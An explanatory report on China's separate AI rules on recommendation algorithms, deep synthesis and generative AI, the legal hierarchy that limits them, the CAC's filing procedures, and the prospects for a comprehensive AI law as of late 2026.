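# China's separate AI rules and its planned comprehensive AI law

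## How Chinese AI rules rank: laws, regulations and ministry rules

China has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 it has regulated AI mainly through three sets of rules. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app's users see. Another covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The latest, from 2023, covers generative AI services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote or led the drafting of all three, and enforces them largely through a filing system in which providers submit details of their algorithms and models to the authorities.

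In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, committed to speeding up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. By early December 2026 no official draft had appeared, and the existing rules still applied. New legislation could replace those rules, merge them into one text, or rank above them and leave most of them in force. The likely outcome depends partly on politics and partly on legal rank, because the rank of a Chinese legal instrument determines what it may contain and how far a judge will rely on it.

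China's present rules divide AI by technology and type of service, not by industry. A hospital's public chatbot and a retailer's, for example, fall under the same generative AI measures. Writers in English often loosely call these rules "sector-specific".

### The order of instruments

The ranking comes from the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the National People's Congress's statute on lawmaking. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, meets in full once a year, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most laws between sessions. Articles 98 and 99 rank the constitution first, followed by laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and ministry rules. The many notices and measures that Chinese lawyers call normative documents rank below all of these.

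| Instrument | Who issues it | Who signs the order | Example that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | NPC or its Standing Committee | President | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Premier | Network data security regulations of 2024 |
| Ministry rule (部门规章) | One or more central departments | Heads of the departments | The rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI |
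| Normative document (规范性文件) | Administrative bodies at any level | No such order needed | Measures of 2025 on labelling AI-generated content |

Ministry rules all carry the same authority under Article 102, so none of the three AI rules outranks the others or a rule from the transport ministry. If two of them conflict, the State Council decides which applies. Where a subject crosses departmental lines, Article 92 requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule from the departments. The CAC and six other departments issued the generative AI measures as a joint rule. Regulations by provincial and city congresses rank below the State Council's regulations but have no fixed rank relative to ministry rules. When a local regulation conflicts with a ministry rule and it is unclear which governs, the State Council can decide to apply the local regulation, but if it favors the ministry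 rule, it must ask the NPC Standing Committee to decide.

The phrase "comprehensive legislation" does not specify the new enactment's rank, but it probably means a law, because the NPC Standing Committee's work plan for 2026 includes AI and the committee does not review the State Council's regulations before they pass. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also promised in July to speed up an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to the technology news site IT之家 in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The rank matters because Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves certain matters to laws, including crimes and punishments and the "basic civil system". The State Council therefore could not use an ordinary regulation to create an AI offence or change the basic rules of civil liability for harm that an AI system causes.

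### What a ministry may not do by rule

Article 91 of the Legislation Law sets the broadest limit on ministry rules, which must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens and organisations, add to their obligations, or expand its own powers. This is why the CAC and its partners open the generative AI measures by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress as their legal basis.

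It is less clear how closely a duty in a ministry rule must follow from its parent law. None of those four laws, as they stood in 2023, mentioned algorithm filing, so the duty to file rests on general wording about network and data security. In an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal level in due course, to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective.

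Central ministries cannot create licences. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the Administrative Licensing Law, the legislature can create them by law, and the State Council by administrative regulation or, where necessary, by decision. Local congresses have a narrower power to create licences, and provincial governments can create temporary ones for up to a year. Under Article 16, ministries may specify how officials administer an existing licence, but may not add conditions to it. Article 17 prohibits creating licences by any means not listed in Articles 14 and 15.

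Under Article 13 of the NPC Standing Committee's Administrative Penalty Law (*中华人民共和国行政处罚法*, 2021), a ministry's power to set penalties depends on whether a law or administrative regulation already punishes the conduct. If so, the ministry may only add detail within the acts, kinds of penalty and ranges set by that law or regulation. Otherwise, it may create warnings, notices of criticism or fines up to a limit set by the State Council.

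A State Council notice (国务院, 2021) set the current limit on fines in ministry rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for conduct that affects citizens' life and health or financial security and has caused harm. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to set a higher fine, and in any case the fine may not exceed what laws and administrative regulations impose for similar conduct. Under further State Council guidance (国务院, 2024), a ministry may not add a fine where a law or regulation already sets penalties for an act but does not include a fine.

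The market regulator's revision of its online trading rules shows how officials draft within these limits. For several breaches, the State Administration for Market Regulation (国家市场监督管理总局, 2025) told its staff to apply any law or administrative regulation that covers the breach. Staff may order the trader to correct the breach and impose a fine of up to 30,000 yuan only if no such law or regulation exists.

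Fines of this size mean little to a large AI company. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover. A ministry that wants penalties that large has to rely on a law, and the generative AI measures do this by referring violations to their parent statutes first. Under the 2021 notice, a fine that a ministry sets on its own is also provisional. If the ministry still needs the fine after some time, and the fine ought to have the force of a law or administrative regulation, the ministry must ask the State Council to start that process. The notice sets no deadline, so a fine can remain at the lower level for years.

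The executive mostly enforces these limits itself. A ministry must report each new rule to the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council may change or annul a rule it finds inappropriate. Article 110 of the Legislation Law lets citizens and companies ask the NPC Standing Committee to review administrative and local regulations, but not ministry rules.

### Filing and licensing

A ministry cannot create a licence, so whether it can create a requirement depends partly on whether that requirement counts as a licence. Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law defines licensing as officials permitting someone to engage in a specific activity after examining their application. The applicant may not begin until the officials agree, and they may refuse.

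Filing (备案) has no comparable definition in a general statute. It ordinarily means giving an authority information for its records so that it can supervise the activity afterwards. The Legislation Law uses the same Chinese word for the ministries' duty to report new rules to the State Council, which is not a request for permission because the ministry has already promulgated the rule. When the State Council turned some business approvals into filings in 2021, it told departments to process complete paperwork on the spot and not to refuse it.

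A filing procedure works as a licence, whatever officials call it, if a company cannot launch until the regulator has examined its product and accepted the result. The CAC's filing for generative AI services can be criticised on this ground because it involves testing and review before a public launch. Defenders can reply that the duty to assess security has some basis in higher law, and that the CAC grants no formal permission. That defence is weaker the more often officials hold services back for substantive reasons.

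Legislators can openly impose this kind of advance check by passing a law. For example, the State Council's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the NPC Standing Committee in August 2026, would allow a self-driving car on the road only after it has passed a test of compliance with traffic rules and its owner has registered it, as Zhang and Peng (张 and 彭, 2026) reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*. An AI law could give a pre-launch check for chatbots the same legal basis.

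### How courts use ministry rules

Under Article 63 of the Administrative Litigation Law, judges decide suits against the government on the basis of laws, administrative regulations and local regulations, and "refer to" (参照) rules. Because "refer to" is weaker, a judge can decline to apply a ministry rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking law or regulation, but cannot strike it down.

A ministry rule counts for less in civil disputes. The generative AI measures, for example, require providers to respect intellectual property when they train models. The lawyer Zeng Lin told the Procuratorate Daily that a court may draw on the measures when it reasons about a provider's duty of care or industry standards, but may not use them as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone has infringed it (Zhong (钟), 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*). Zeng says copyright rules for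 training data still have to come from a revised Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

This is one practitioner's reading, but it fits the Supreme People's Court's 2009 provisions on what judges may cite. It also fits a February 2024 decision by the Guangzhou Internet Court about a company whose service had generated images of the Japanese character Ultraman. The court found infringement under the Copyright Law. It used the measures to decide what care the company should have taken, and faulted it for having no complaints channel, risk warnings or labels. Contract law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 153 of the Civil Code, a contract can be void for breaching a mandatory provision of a law or administrative regulation, but breaching a ministry rule does not by itself make it void.

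### From work plan to law

A law normally begins as an entry in a plan. The NPC Standing Committee draws up five-year and annual plans, and the State Council draws up its own annual plan, which has to fit with them. None of these plans creates legal duties for companies. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 15 bills already under review, 19 bills for first review, and a group of preparatory projects that various bodies are still researching or drafting. AI is in the preparatory group, with no date. The plan also commits the committee to reporting major legislative matters to the Communist Party's central leadership for instructions, so the legislature does not decide a project's pace alone.

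A preparatory project can still move quickly. The revision of the Lawyers Law was also a preparatory project, yet the committee had a draft of it on the agenda in August 2026. The list for that session in the People's Daily, 人民日报's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), also included a second draft of the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the annual plan does not name. A general clause in the plan allows such additions when the Party leadership wants them. However, both bills amend existing laws, while an AI law would have to be written from scratch. None of the ten bills on the August list was an AI law.

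A State Council department usually drafts laws, and the Ministry of Justice, the State Council's legislative office, organises the drafting of important laws on public administration. Under Article 57 of the Legislation Law, an NPC special committee or the Standing Committee's staff may organise the drafting of laws of a "comprehensive or fundamental nature". They may also bring in outside experts or commission a draft from them.

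The State Council then submits the bill, and the Council of Chairpersons, the small group that runs the Standing Committee's agenda, decides whether to take it up. A bill generally goes through three reviews at separate meetings:

1. The sponsor explains the bill, and members discuss it in groups. For the road traffic revision, Justice Minister He Rong gave this explanation on the State Council's behalf.
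2. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on its changes to the draft and on the main points at issue.
3. The same committee reports on the outcome of its deliberations, and members consider the revised text.

Two reviews are enough when the parties broadly agree. One can be enough in an emergency, or when they agree on a narrow bill or a partial amendment. After a meeting, the committee publishes the draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. Ministries sometimes release a draft law before the first review, but the Legislation Law does not require them to. The lack of a published draft in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how far the government has got with drafting.

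A bill passes if more than half of the Standing Committee's full membership votes for it. The President signs the order promulgating it, and the law itself must state when it takes effect. If serious disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end the review.

The committee reviews bills at different speeds. It first reviewed a revision of the Banking Supervision Law in December 2025 and did not return to it until August 2026, according to 法治日报's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议有关法律案前瞻* (2026). The Water Law revision moved faster. It was due for first review in 2026, had reached a second draft by August, and was one of the two bills in the headline of 新华社's report on the opening of the November session, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026). Even at the Water Law's speed, an AI bill would probably need most of a year after its introduction, unless the leadership shortened the process.

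Passing a comprehensive AI law would not by itself end the existing ministry rules. Where a law calls for supporting provisions, the responsible bodies have one year from its effective date to issue them, unless the law sets another period. Older rules stay in force until the issuing departments or the State Council act, but any provision that contravenes the new law can be amended or annulled under Article 107. Departments make many of these changes themselves, often in batches. For example, in the decision that revised the online trading rules, the State Administration for Market Regulation cited new and revised laws and regulations as a reason for repealing one ministry rule and amending 16 others.

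## 2021–2023: separate rules for recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI

The CAC and its partner departments issued the three AI rules between December 2021 and July 2023, each in response to technology that had alarmed officials. The CAC's main job is to control online content, so it started with recommendation algorithms, which get little attention in AI policy debates abroad. The first rule does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", as Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment history of the first two rules.

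### Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022)

The first rule goes back to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, and by 2016 the app was China's most popular source of news among news apps. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan argues that before Toutiao let an algorithm choose stories, the Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring one.

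The CAC first responded in part, with December 2019 rules on online content that directed platforms to intervene manually so that lists of hot topics showed politically desirable material. A year later the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that needed new internet rules. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and issued the final text on 31 December jointly with the market regulator and the ministries responsible for industry and public security.

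By then the rule also covered concerns unrelated to news. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how the algorithms of two delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the outcry over this article had led to the provision on workers. The final text also added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) suggest in *Translation*, their English version of the rule, that the market regulator probably requested this ban. 齐鲁晚报 (2022) reported in *四部门联合发布《互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定》* that the official announcement gave price discrimination against regular customers, addictive design and algorithmic discrimination as further reasons for the rule. But the final text dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

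The *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China, and exempt neither small firms nor researchers. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm:

- generation and synthesis, such as software that writes text or alters a picture;
- personalised recommendation, such as a short-video feed;
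- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics;
- search and filtering, such as a shop's search results;
- dispatching and decision-making, such as software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and promote matching content on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. They may not fake likes, manipulate rankings to influence public opinion, or build models that lead users into addiction or overspending. Under Articles 16 and 17, providers must tell users that they use algorithms, let them switch off recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics, and let them delete the tags attached to them. If an algorithm greatly affects a user's interests, the provider must give an explanation. Articles 18 to 21 protect minors, older people, workers and consumers. If a service has public opinion or social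 mobilisation capacity, its provider must also file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment.

The penalties vary by article. If a provider fails to file or offers no off switch, for example, officials apply any law or administrative regulation that covers the breach. If none does, they warn or criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The upper figure equals the State Council's general ceiling for fines in ministry rules. For breaches of the articles on workers, price discrimination, minors and monopoly, the provisions set no penalty and refer officials to other laws and rules. Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulation on internet information services.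 None of these covers riders' schedules, so enforcing the article on workers depends on labour law.

The delivery platforms did respond. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in its public filing that its algorithm makes four time estimates and uses the longest. Sheehan found only anecdotal evidence on riders' conditions, but it suggested that the work was still gruelling. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), the same four departments launched a campaign in November 2024 against price discrimination, harm to gig workers and other familiar problems, so the rule had not ended them.

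### Deep synthesis (in force January 2023)

In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1990s television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. That August the face-swapping app Zao topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days. The CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator responded in November with rules on online audio and video that banned AI-made fake news and required labels on false footage. The CAC warned in an official question-and-answer, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), that deepfakes could amplify existing risks to national security, social stability and people's rights. Sheehan considers these rules a hasty response whose scope and labelling duties were too vague.

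The replacement covers much more than deepfakes, and the technology company Tencent may have contributed to that. In a May 2020 report, its research institute argued that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media. The CAC adopted the term in its draft of January 2022 and defined it broadly enough to include text generation and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired, since a rule limited to deepfakes would not have covered most of Tencent's AI products. However, Sheehan does not rule out that officials had planned a broad rule anyway.

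The CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry signed the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* on 25 November 2022. The provisions name the same four higher instruments as the first rule. They distinguish service providers, which offer deep synthesis to users, from technical supporters, which supply the technology behind the service. If a developer licenses face-swapping software to a video app, the developer is the supporter and the app's operator is the provider. The provisions define a supporter circularly, as any organisation or individual that gives "technical support", so the term could include a cloud host as well as a model developer.

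Only providers must verify users' real identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, correct false information and label the output. They must put a technical mark that does not interfere with use on all output, and add a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, for instance by a cloned voice, a swapped face, or a chat or writing tool that imitates a person. Nobody may remove these labels.

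Both providers and supporters must keep training data secure, regularly check their algorithms and file them. If their tools edit faces or voices, they must prompt the user to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. They must also assess the security of tools that generate faces or voices, or that generate objects and scenes that may affect national security or the national image. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their assessments and filings.

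Article 22 sets no fine but requires officials to punish violations under existing laws and administrative regulations, more heavily where the consequences are serious. If none of those covers a breach, officials must rely mainly on Article 21, which allows them to require a company to suspend new accounts or other services that pose a substantial information security risk. They cannot use this power against every missing label, because not every missing label creates such a risk.

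### Generative AI services (in force August 2023)

Five days after the three departments signed the deep synthesis rule, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule already covered text generation and question answering, so the CAC could have relied on it. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that officials considered it inadequate because they had designed it for deepfakes, and the labels it required did little about the problems of text from large language models or the range of uses for one model. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet.

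The CAC published a draft of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 11 April 2023, and its leadership meeting approved the measures on 23 May. It issued them in July with six other bodies: the state planning commission, the education, science, industry and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator. The official explanation, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* (2023), lists false information, misuse of personal information, data security and bias among the reasons for the measures. It also quotes a Politburo meeting on the need to develop general-purpose AI while guarding against its risks.

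The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Unlike the first two rules, they are not limited to internet information services, so they also cover offline products. A company or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public is exempt, even if it sells the service abroad. Where the state has separate provisions for news, film or artistic work, Article 2 gives those provisions precedence. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes such work as outside the measures altogether, but Article 2 does not exempt it where no separate provisions exist.

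Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect others' intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make the training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Under Article 8, they must give data labelers clear instructions and training, and check the quality of the labeling. These duties cover work done before launch, so a developer planning a public service cannot safely ignore them during the research stage, even though that stage is exempt.

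The rules on output ban certain content, including incitement to subvert state power and "false and harmful information". Article 9 holds the provider responsible as a producer of online content, a heavier responsibility than hosting what users post. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the cause by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. If inspectors ask, the provider must also tell them where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

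Article 21 refers first to the penalties in the four laws that the measures cite as their legal basis. Where no law or administrative regulation applies, officials may warn or publicly criticise the provider and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they may suspend the service, but the measures set no fines of their own.

### What changed after the April draft

The draft did contain a fine, and much of it was stricter. The lawyer Cai Peng (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two texts side by side for the firm Zhong Lun. The main differences are these:

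| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China gets no service |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective steps to improve them |
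| Prohibited output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no deadline |
| Users' identity | Provider must require real identity details | No such clause |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Only services with public opinion or social mobilisation capacity |
| Fine set by the rule | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

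Developers could not have met the draft's standard for accuracy, because language models sometimes produce false statements. The final wording requires them to make an effort, which they can document. The research exemption mattered more to businesses that only wanted to use the technology. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), written for Han Kun, notes that the exemption reduced the compliance burden on developers and reassured companies that had hesitated to connect a model to their internal systems.

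The final generative AI measures dropped the draft's real-name clause, but online chatbots also fall under the deep synthesis rule, and Article 9 of that rule still requires providers to verify users' identities. The final measures also added powers and duties. Article 20 requires the CAC to have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules, and Article 7 extends the lawful-source requirement to underlying models.

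### The three rules compared

| | Algorithm recommendation | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | CAC and three others | CAC and two others | CAC and six others |
| Scope | Internet information services that use any of five algorithm types | Internet information services that generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes | Generative services for the public in mainland China, online or offline |
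| Regulated party | Service provider | Service provider, technical supporter, user, app store | Provider, including one that supplies a programming interface; some duties for users |
| Exemptions | None for research or in-house use | None for research or in-house use | Research and in-house use without a public service |
| Main duties | Promote approved content; offer an off switch; protect workers and consumers | Verify identity; review inputs and outputs; label output; get consent for edited faces and voices | Use lawful training data; prevent and correct banned output; protect user data |
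| Filing and security assessment | Services with public opinion or social mobilisation capacity | Same test for providers; supporters also file | Same test |
| Sanctions | Higher laws first; fine of up to 100,000 yuan for some breaches | Higher laws only | Higher laws first; warning, correction order or suspension, but no fine |
| Higher instruments cited | Three data and security laws; State Council internet regulation | Same as for recommendation | Same three laws, plus the law on scientific and technological progress |

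### Where the rules overlap

A company that runs a public chatbot in an app can fall under all three rules. Its model is a "generation and synthesis" algorithm under Article 2 of the recommendation provisions, although a chatbot does not recommend anything in the ordinary sense. Question answering falls within the first category of technology in the deep synthesis definition (Article 23). Article 2 of the generative AI measures covers text services offered to the public.

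The company then owes several versions of the same duty. It needs a complaints channel under Article 22 of the recommendation rule, Article 12 of the deep synthesis rule and Article 15 of the generative AI rule. Article 13 of the recommendation rule and Article 6 of the deep synthesis rule address fake news, while Article 4 of the generative AI rule bans false and harmful information. In *虚拟数字人系列之六*, another Han Kun analysis, Duan, Xu and Wang (2022) found that three earlier sets of rules, including the recommendation rule, already covered synthetic content in general terms when the CAC drafted the deep synthesis rule.

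Cross-references remove some of the duplication. Article 17 of the generative AI measures and Article 19 of the deep synthesis rule both refer providers to the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions. Article 12 of the generative AI measures refers to the deep synthesis rule for labels. Article 12 mentions only "images, videos and other" generated content, but the deep synthesis rule expressly includes chat and writing services. A lawyer who read only Article 12 might miss that a chatbot's text can need a conspicuous label.

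These links also make the rules hard to repeal separately. If the CAC repealed the recommendation provisions, the other two rules would refer to a filing procedure that no longer existed. The 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*) also depend on all three rules to define their scope.

The penalties are less consistent. If the chatbot's operator never files its algorithm and no higher law punishes that failure, the recommendation provisions allow a fine for refusing to correct it, the deep synthesis provisions contain no penalty of their own, and the generative AI measures allow suspension of the service. All three rules have equal legal rank. Under the Legislation Law, newer and more specific provisions generally prevail over others issued by the same body, but different groups of departments issued these rules. Because the generative AI measures require providers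 to file under the recommendation provisions, officials could reasonably impose the fine in those provisions. A provider could answer that the fine was deliberately left out of the later measures.

The deep synthesis rule and the generative AI measures also classify companies differently, which can leave it unclear which company must label output. If a developer sells access to its model through a programming interface and another company runs the app, the developer appears to be a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rule, with no duty to label output. But under Article 22 of the generative AI measures, supplying the interface can make the same developer a provider. Providers must label output according to the deep synthesis rule, which places that duty on the company running the service.

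The meaning of "user" also changes. In the recommendation provisions, a user is mainly someone who receives information, while in the later rules, which use a different Chinese word (使用者 instead of 用户), it is someone who makes content with the tool. These changes may partly reflect different drafters within the CAC. Sheehan infers that its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two rules and its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the third. That fits the change from "supporter" to a broader "provider", but it cannot explain differences between the first two texts.

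### Arguments for and against separate rules

Speed is the strongest argument for separate rules. The CAC had a draft on generative AI a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final measures followed three months later. A bill in the NPC Standing Committee would normally still have been under review. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, a single law for many uses of AI, but negotiations in Europe were slow, so they had to proceed without it.

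Officials also learned from each attempt. Sheehan reports that at early meetings about algorithm filings, CAC staff understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives fell back on metaphors. The CAC could then reuse the filing system in later rules. It could also replace a failed provision without reopening a whole statute, as when it moved from vague labelling duties in 2019 to a specific list of services in 2022.

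Supporters of separate rules also claim that they are more precise. A Chinese legal article published in translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for regulating algorithms differently according to the type and severity of the harm they cause. For example, requiring consent from the person shown makes sense for face-swapping but would mean little for a search engine. The three rules only partly follow this principle. The recommendation provisions put news feeds and delivery riders' schedules under one definition. The generative AI measures apply to both poetry generators and medical chatbots, and only the filing and assessment duties depend on the service's influence over the public.

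Much of the burden falls on companies. Sheehan writes that some had to make more than five filings for a single app, each for a different algorithm, and that regulators accepted the resulting confusion in order to keep up with the technology. Large platforms can hire people to work out how the rules fit together, but a small developer may struggle to tell whether it is a supporter or a provider.

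The rules also leave gaps because they mostly cover online content and services offered to the public. The generative AI measures do not cover an employer that uses a generative model in-house to sort job applications, though the Personal Information Protection Law still applies. They also do not cover a laboratory that trains a very powerful model but offers no service to the public in mainland China. This exemption protects research, but it also means that a developer has no duties under the measures unless it offers its model to the public, however dangerous the model may be.

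The rules' low legal rank makes the remaining problems harder to fix. The CAC and its partners can amend the rules to rewrite definitions and remove duplicate duties, but they have little room to raise penalties because fines in ministry rules are capped.

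## 2022–2026: how the filing system works and how it grew

Since the three rules allow only small fines or none, the CAC's strongest tool is filing, which can keep a service from reaching the public. A company may face up to three procedures. Algorithm filing came first, with the recommendation provisions of March 2022. The CAC later added a more demanding filing for generative AI services. Local offices also run a lighter procedure, registration, for apps that call a model someone else has already filed. The names are confusing because officials use the same word, 备案 (*beian*), for algorithm filing and generative AI service filing. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a study of the Chinese and British registers, uses it for registration as well.

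| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A news feed, a face-swapping tool, a chatbot's algorithm | A chatbot that runs on the company's own model | An app that calls another company's filed model |
| Reviewer | National or provincial CAC, online | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local office |
| Provider's deadline | 10 working days after launch | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
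| Regulator's deadline | 30 working days | None in the 2023 measures | None in the 2023 measures |
| Security assessment report | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Required | Not required |
| Proof of completion | Algorithm filing number | Service filing number | "Online number" (上线编号) |
| If the application fails | Officials give reasons; provider completes the papers | Provider revises the papers or the model and applies again | Same |

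### Which services have to file

A provider must use any of these procedures only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". None of the three AI rules defines this phrase, so lawyers take its meaning from the CAC's older provisions on security assessment. Wang and Yang explain in *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, a note for the law firm Guantao, that those provisions list forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). The provisions cover a product even if one of these is only an added feature. They also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

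Wang and Yang advise companies to assume that any information service for the public may meet the test. Pi and colleagues found that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including image generators and programming interfaces open to users. The test therefore excludes very little, so the CAC gave companies less relief than the wording suggests when it added the test to the final generative AI measures.

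### Algorithm filing

A provider files its algorithm through a CAC website. According to the Guangzhou government's guide to the three procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provider first enters its company details and can enter the algorithm only after officials accept them. The main documents are a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. On the form, the provider also gives the number of monthly active users, how users reach the algorithm in the app, and the measures that protect minors.

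The CAC supplies seven self-assessment templates, which Pi and colleagues compared. A company that dispatches delivery riders has to describe how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions. A personalised feed needs safeguards for the diversity of content, and a chatbot's report has to cover the security of its model and data. The different templates partly address the complaint that one procedure treats very different technologies alike.

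Under Article 24 of the recommendation provisions, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, so the text allows a company to launch before filing. Under Article 25, officials have 30 working days to accept a complete set of papers, issue a number and publish the entry. If papers are missing, which is the only ground for refusal in the article, officials must refuse the filing within the same period and explain why.

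The provider must then display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry. It has 10 working days to report a change and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service. If it obtained the filing by concealing facts or submitting false papers, officials revoke the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases they also impose the same suspension and fine as for refusing to file. The provisions leave penalties for skipping the separate security assessment under Article 27 to other laws and rules.

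The CAC makes little of this information public. For each filing accepted since August 2022, it has published only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose, the filing number and a short plain-language description. It releases the filings in batches as Word documents, so researchers have to download and combine the files to search the register.

### Generative AI service filing

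Article 17 of the generative AI measures mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing, but the CAC also runs a second kind of filing and cites the measures as the basis for it in its notices. Pi and colleagues call the result a de facto dual system, in which algorithm filing covers a service's behaviour and its effects on users, and the newer filing covers the model itself.

The Guangzhou guide sets out the newer procedure in this order:

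1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the application form.
2. It prepares the papers, tests its own model and sets up accounts for the reviewers.
3. The provincial office examines the papers and tests the model. If either falls short, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model, following the office's comments, and submits again.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews the papers again and carries out its own technical assessment.
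5. The CAC issues a number and publishes the entry, or the company has to start the filing again.

The company submits the form with its security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for annotating training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its added content filters, so reviewers can see what the model produces before filtering.

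Local practice varies. According to *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (Cui, Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an unofficial guide for companies, applicants in Beijing queue for a preliminary review and then must pass an on-site test before the local office gives them the main form. Guangdong also holds a preliminary test, and asks for ten accounts with filters and ten without. Zhejiang takes electronic copies and a disc first, and the stamped paper version only after corrections. At the national stage, by the guide's account, the CAC brings in experts and consults other authorities, including those for industry and public security.

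The Guangzhou guide suggests allowing about five months for preparation: one to organise the data, two to train the model and two to adjust it. Neither the guide nor the measures set a time limit for the official review that follows. This uncertainty may matter more than the paperwork for a company planning a product launch.

A company needs this filing if it offers the public a model it trained itself or an unfiled open-source model running on its own servers. The requirement is less clear when a company modifies a filed model. Cui and colleagues tell companies that any fine-tuning, meaning further training on their own data, requires a new filing. But the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) note in *企业AI备案了吗？* that no public rule sets how much fine-tuning requires one. They would look at whether the company has altered the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), substantially changed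 its abilities or gained independent control of it. In their view, writing prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents does not normally require a new filing.

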